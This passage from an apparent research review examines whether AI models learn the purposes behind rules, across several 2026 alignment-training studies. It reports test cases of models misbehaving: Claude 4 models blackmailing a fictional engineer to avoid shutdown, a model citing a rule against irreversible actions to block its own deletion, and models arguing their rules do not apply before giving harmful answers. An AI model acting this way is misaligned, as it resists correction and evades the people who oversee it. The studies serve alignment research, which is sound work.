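| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse resembles riding a horse through a park that bans vehicles, because it follows a rule's wording but not its purpose. A rule against irreversible actions presumably exists so that people can correct mistakes, and a system that uses the rule to justify blocking its own deletion makes that harder. Someone who knew the purpose would find the argument from the wording much less convincing. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one set of five rules and one kind of misbehaviour.

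### The case for explicit rules

Li and colleagues relate their comparison to a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on explaining values and developing good judgement, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on clear rules. The idea behind explaining values is that understanding why a rule exists helps a model work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention, where a model that knows only the rule will struggle.

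The argument for rules is that values may be too vague to control behaviour in unfamiliar situations, while a longer list of rules covers more of those situations directly. It is also easier to check whether a model has obeyed a specific instruction than whether it has acted on a value. The improvement from subrules partly supports this argument. So does another finding by Li and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human".

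However, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* found that models were more lenient when judging by a full set of rules, including on some of the most important rules in the Model Spec, such as one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and one about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. If models also follow rules less strictly when there are many of them, each added subrule could slightly weaken the others.

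The experiment supports explaining rules as well as stating them. It doesn't show that reasons can replace rules, because the specification with reasons still contained all five rules.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with the same kind of misbehaviour in its own models. In tests, some Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated scenarios that closely resembled the tests, in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means such as sabotaging a competing system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model avoided such means and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but the rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

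They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. The new responses still made the right choices, but now discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best version reduced misaligned choices to about 3 per cent.

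A much smaller dataset worked equally well, although it looked quite different from the test. In its conversations, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice. In one example, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a security architect for a power grid says that automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10 per cent of the network. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. He says attackers now exploit the approval delay, and asks how far to raise the limit.

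Claude doesn't recommend a number. It advises the architect to find out first why the 2019 response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause. It also suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps immediately while people approve the riskier ones. The answer treats the limit as a solution to a past problem that may no longer exist, as someone who understood the rule would. But the architect had already explained where the rule came from, so again the model didn't have to discover its purpose.

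Training on the advice dataset, which contained about 3 million tokens (words and fragments of words), matched the result of training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. Claude wrote most of the dataset. It drafted a question posing a dilemma based on part of the constitution, improved the question and answered it. Then it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. The rate of misaligned choices was about 1 per cent with the full process, 2 per cent without the step that improved the question, and 19 per cent without the final rewrite.

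Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The rewriting step is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because rewriting could improve everything about an answer, including its tone and the soundness of its advice. The experiment shows that better answers make a great difference, but not which improvement was responsible. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would need two sets of answers with the same recommendations and length, only one of which gave the real reasons.

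### Whether the content of a reason matters

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried something similar with small models. They trained a model on maths problems with boxed final answers, then asked it questions that weren't about maths. After training on these examples alone, the model boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers. When each training answer began with the statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. When they replaced that statement with a remark that this was one question from a larger set, the rate was still 62.5 per cent.

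De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why an irrelevant sentence helped so much. Its effect means that researchers who add reasons to training data should compare them with filler, since some of the gain may be unrelated to the content of the reasons. The "reason" in this case was also just a statement of the rule, with no explanation of what the boxes were for.

Their experiment on animal welfare comes closer to testing whether models learn purposes. They took advice that gave explicit weight to animal suffering and made a second version with the same recommendations but ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on the second version expressed less concern for animals in their answers to new questions, so the content of the reasons evidently mattered. However, the score measured how much concern the answers expressed, so a model could score well by learning to talk about animals more.

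The record of Anthropic's released models doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. But Anthropic changed many other parts of its training over the same period. It also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training, which suggests it had learned how to behave in only one kind of scenario.

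Explanations may not be the only way to get good behaviour in new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements well beyond the subjects they trained it on.

### Reciting a reason and acting on it

Both of the May studies came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic had already based its constitution on the idea that principles work better when they are explained. Its researchers did check whether a model could memorise the constitution without being influenced by it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the document better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. That is encouraging, but all three could improve simply because a model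 had trained on more documents. The researchers also got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can report what its character is supposed to believe and still give a different answer when asked for its own view.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter based loosely on fairness, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. They trained others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments for which both approaches gave the same answer, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. A model trained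 on 190 million tokens that included the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers next replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It could still recall the charter's clauses, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Its choices also became more sensitive to price, and it departed from the charter more readily when the required crew cost more. Someone who cared about fairness would presumably accept some extra cost for it.

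The result is less surprising than the figure of 2 per cent makes it look, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives equally well and gave the model no evidence about which should take priority. The 2 per cent that did distinguish between them all favoured profit. A new employee who had read the company's charter but saw managers ignore it whenever it cost money might also conclude that profit came first. Unlike the model, though, she would probably stop saying that the company put its charter first.

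Teaching a rule through documents also worked poorly when the fine-tuning left that rule out. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in the fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the larger of two models and from 26 to 37 per cent in the smaller. In another experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

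Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also tested cheese preferences. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on five rules, including to avoid harm, to be honest and to prefer certain cheeses common in America. One version of the rules gave no reasons, and another said that the model should follow them because its constitution assigned them. A third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked to explain their choices, the models trained with a reason each cited the one they had learned.

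The reasons made little difference to behaviour. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three models gave harmful answers at similar rates. In 92 per cent of those answers, the models' reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent of harmful answers from the original gpt-oss-20b after the same further training. Learning the rules, with or without reasons, apparently made the models more likely to produce such arguments.

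This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that reasons greatly reduced such arguments. But their models faced a temptation in a test, whereas Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the misbehaviour itself. The reasons also differed in quality. In the loyalty version, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason omits the people who would get hurt, so this version doesn't fairly test a rule explained by its actual purpose. The researchers also trained only one model on each version.

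Later training often weakened the models' preference for America but mostly left their preference for the cheeses intact. In the version based on loyalty, the preference for the cheeses was supposed to follow from the loyalty, so a model that held it for that reason should have lost both together. Instead, the preference for the cheeses seems to have continued without its original support, like the beliefs about women's work that outlasted the plough. No version was consistently better at preserving its preferences.

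### What later training does

Developers train their models extensively after teaching them rules, mostly in skills such as maths and programming. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. The researchers trained one model on stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, and another on similar material in which they behave badly. Both sets included the AI's reasons for its choice. After training in reasoning, the differences between the models mostly disappeared, except on questions that closely resembled the documents. On several tests, both models did better than one trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making the subject more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. It didn't test documents about a specification, so this is only indirect evidence against Li and colleagues'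 method.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy found that unrelated fine-tuning could erase the good behaviour of models trained with Li and colleagues' approach while leaving their abilities intact, although models that had trained on the documents kept more of the good behaviour. The effects of giving models reasons seem to last when later training supports them, fade to varying degrees when it is neutral, and often fail to last when it rewards the opposite behaviour.

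*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules and behaviour agree, adjusting one or both, and reports improvements on principles that weren't in the training. But a model can become consistent by stating a worse rule and following it, so agreement alone doesn't show that the rule's purpose guides the model's behaviour.

### When the reason no longer holds

A model that has learned a rule's purpose should behave differently when circumstances change. Li and colleagues tested their cheese models on new products and political questions. A more direct test would be to tell the same models that Brie had become cheaper and easier to find than cream cheese. The affordability model should switch to Brie, and the America model should not. If neither switched, the affordability documents would have taught the first model to favor cheap things in general without connecting that value to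 its choice of cheese.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to show what can go wrong when an assistant preserves values that suited earlier conditions. Each simulated person gradually learns which values work in the current environment. Her assistant keeps a record of her values, and its influence pulls her back towards that record. If the environment changes at a steady rate, the values of a single person with an assistant end up behind it by

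(α + λ) / (λ*w*) time steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its record and *w* is how fast she learns from the environment. With the paper's standard values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant she would be only 20 behind. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the delay would fall to 24.

Faster updating helps, but it only makes the assistant better at copying the values of the person it assists. The assistant in this model never observes the environment and has no information about what her values are for. An assistant with that information might detect that conditions had changed before she did. The model also assumes that some set of values is best for each environment, which makes it easy to measure how outdated her values are. With real norms, people may disagree about whether the reason for a norm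 still applies.

A system that can recognise when a rule has outlived its purpose could also use that ability to excuse itself from rules that still matter. In both cases it would argue that the rule doesn't apply, as Khursheed and colleagues' models did before nearly all their harmful answers. An observer could tell the cases apart only by checking whether the argument was true. As a compromise, the system could argue openly against a rule that seems unjust but let humans make the final decision, which is one of the instructions Kutasov and colleagues used to generate their best training responses. This would suit the limit on the power grid, which engineers can discuss before they change it, but would help less when a driverless car is at a red light that never changes and nobody is around to ask.
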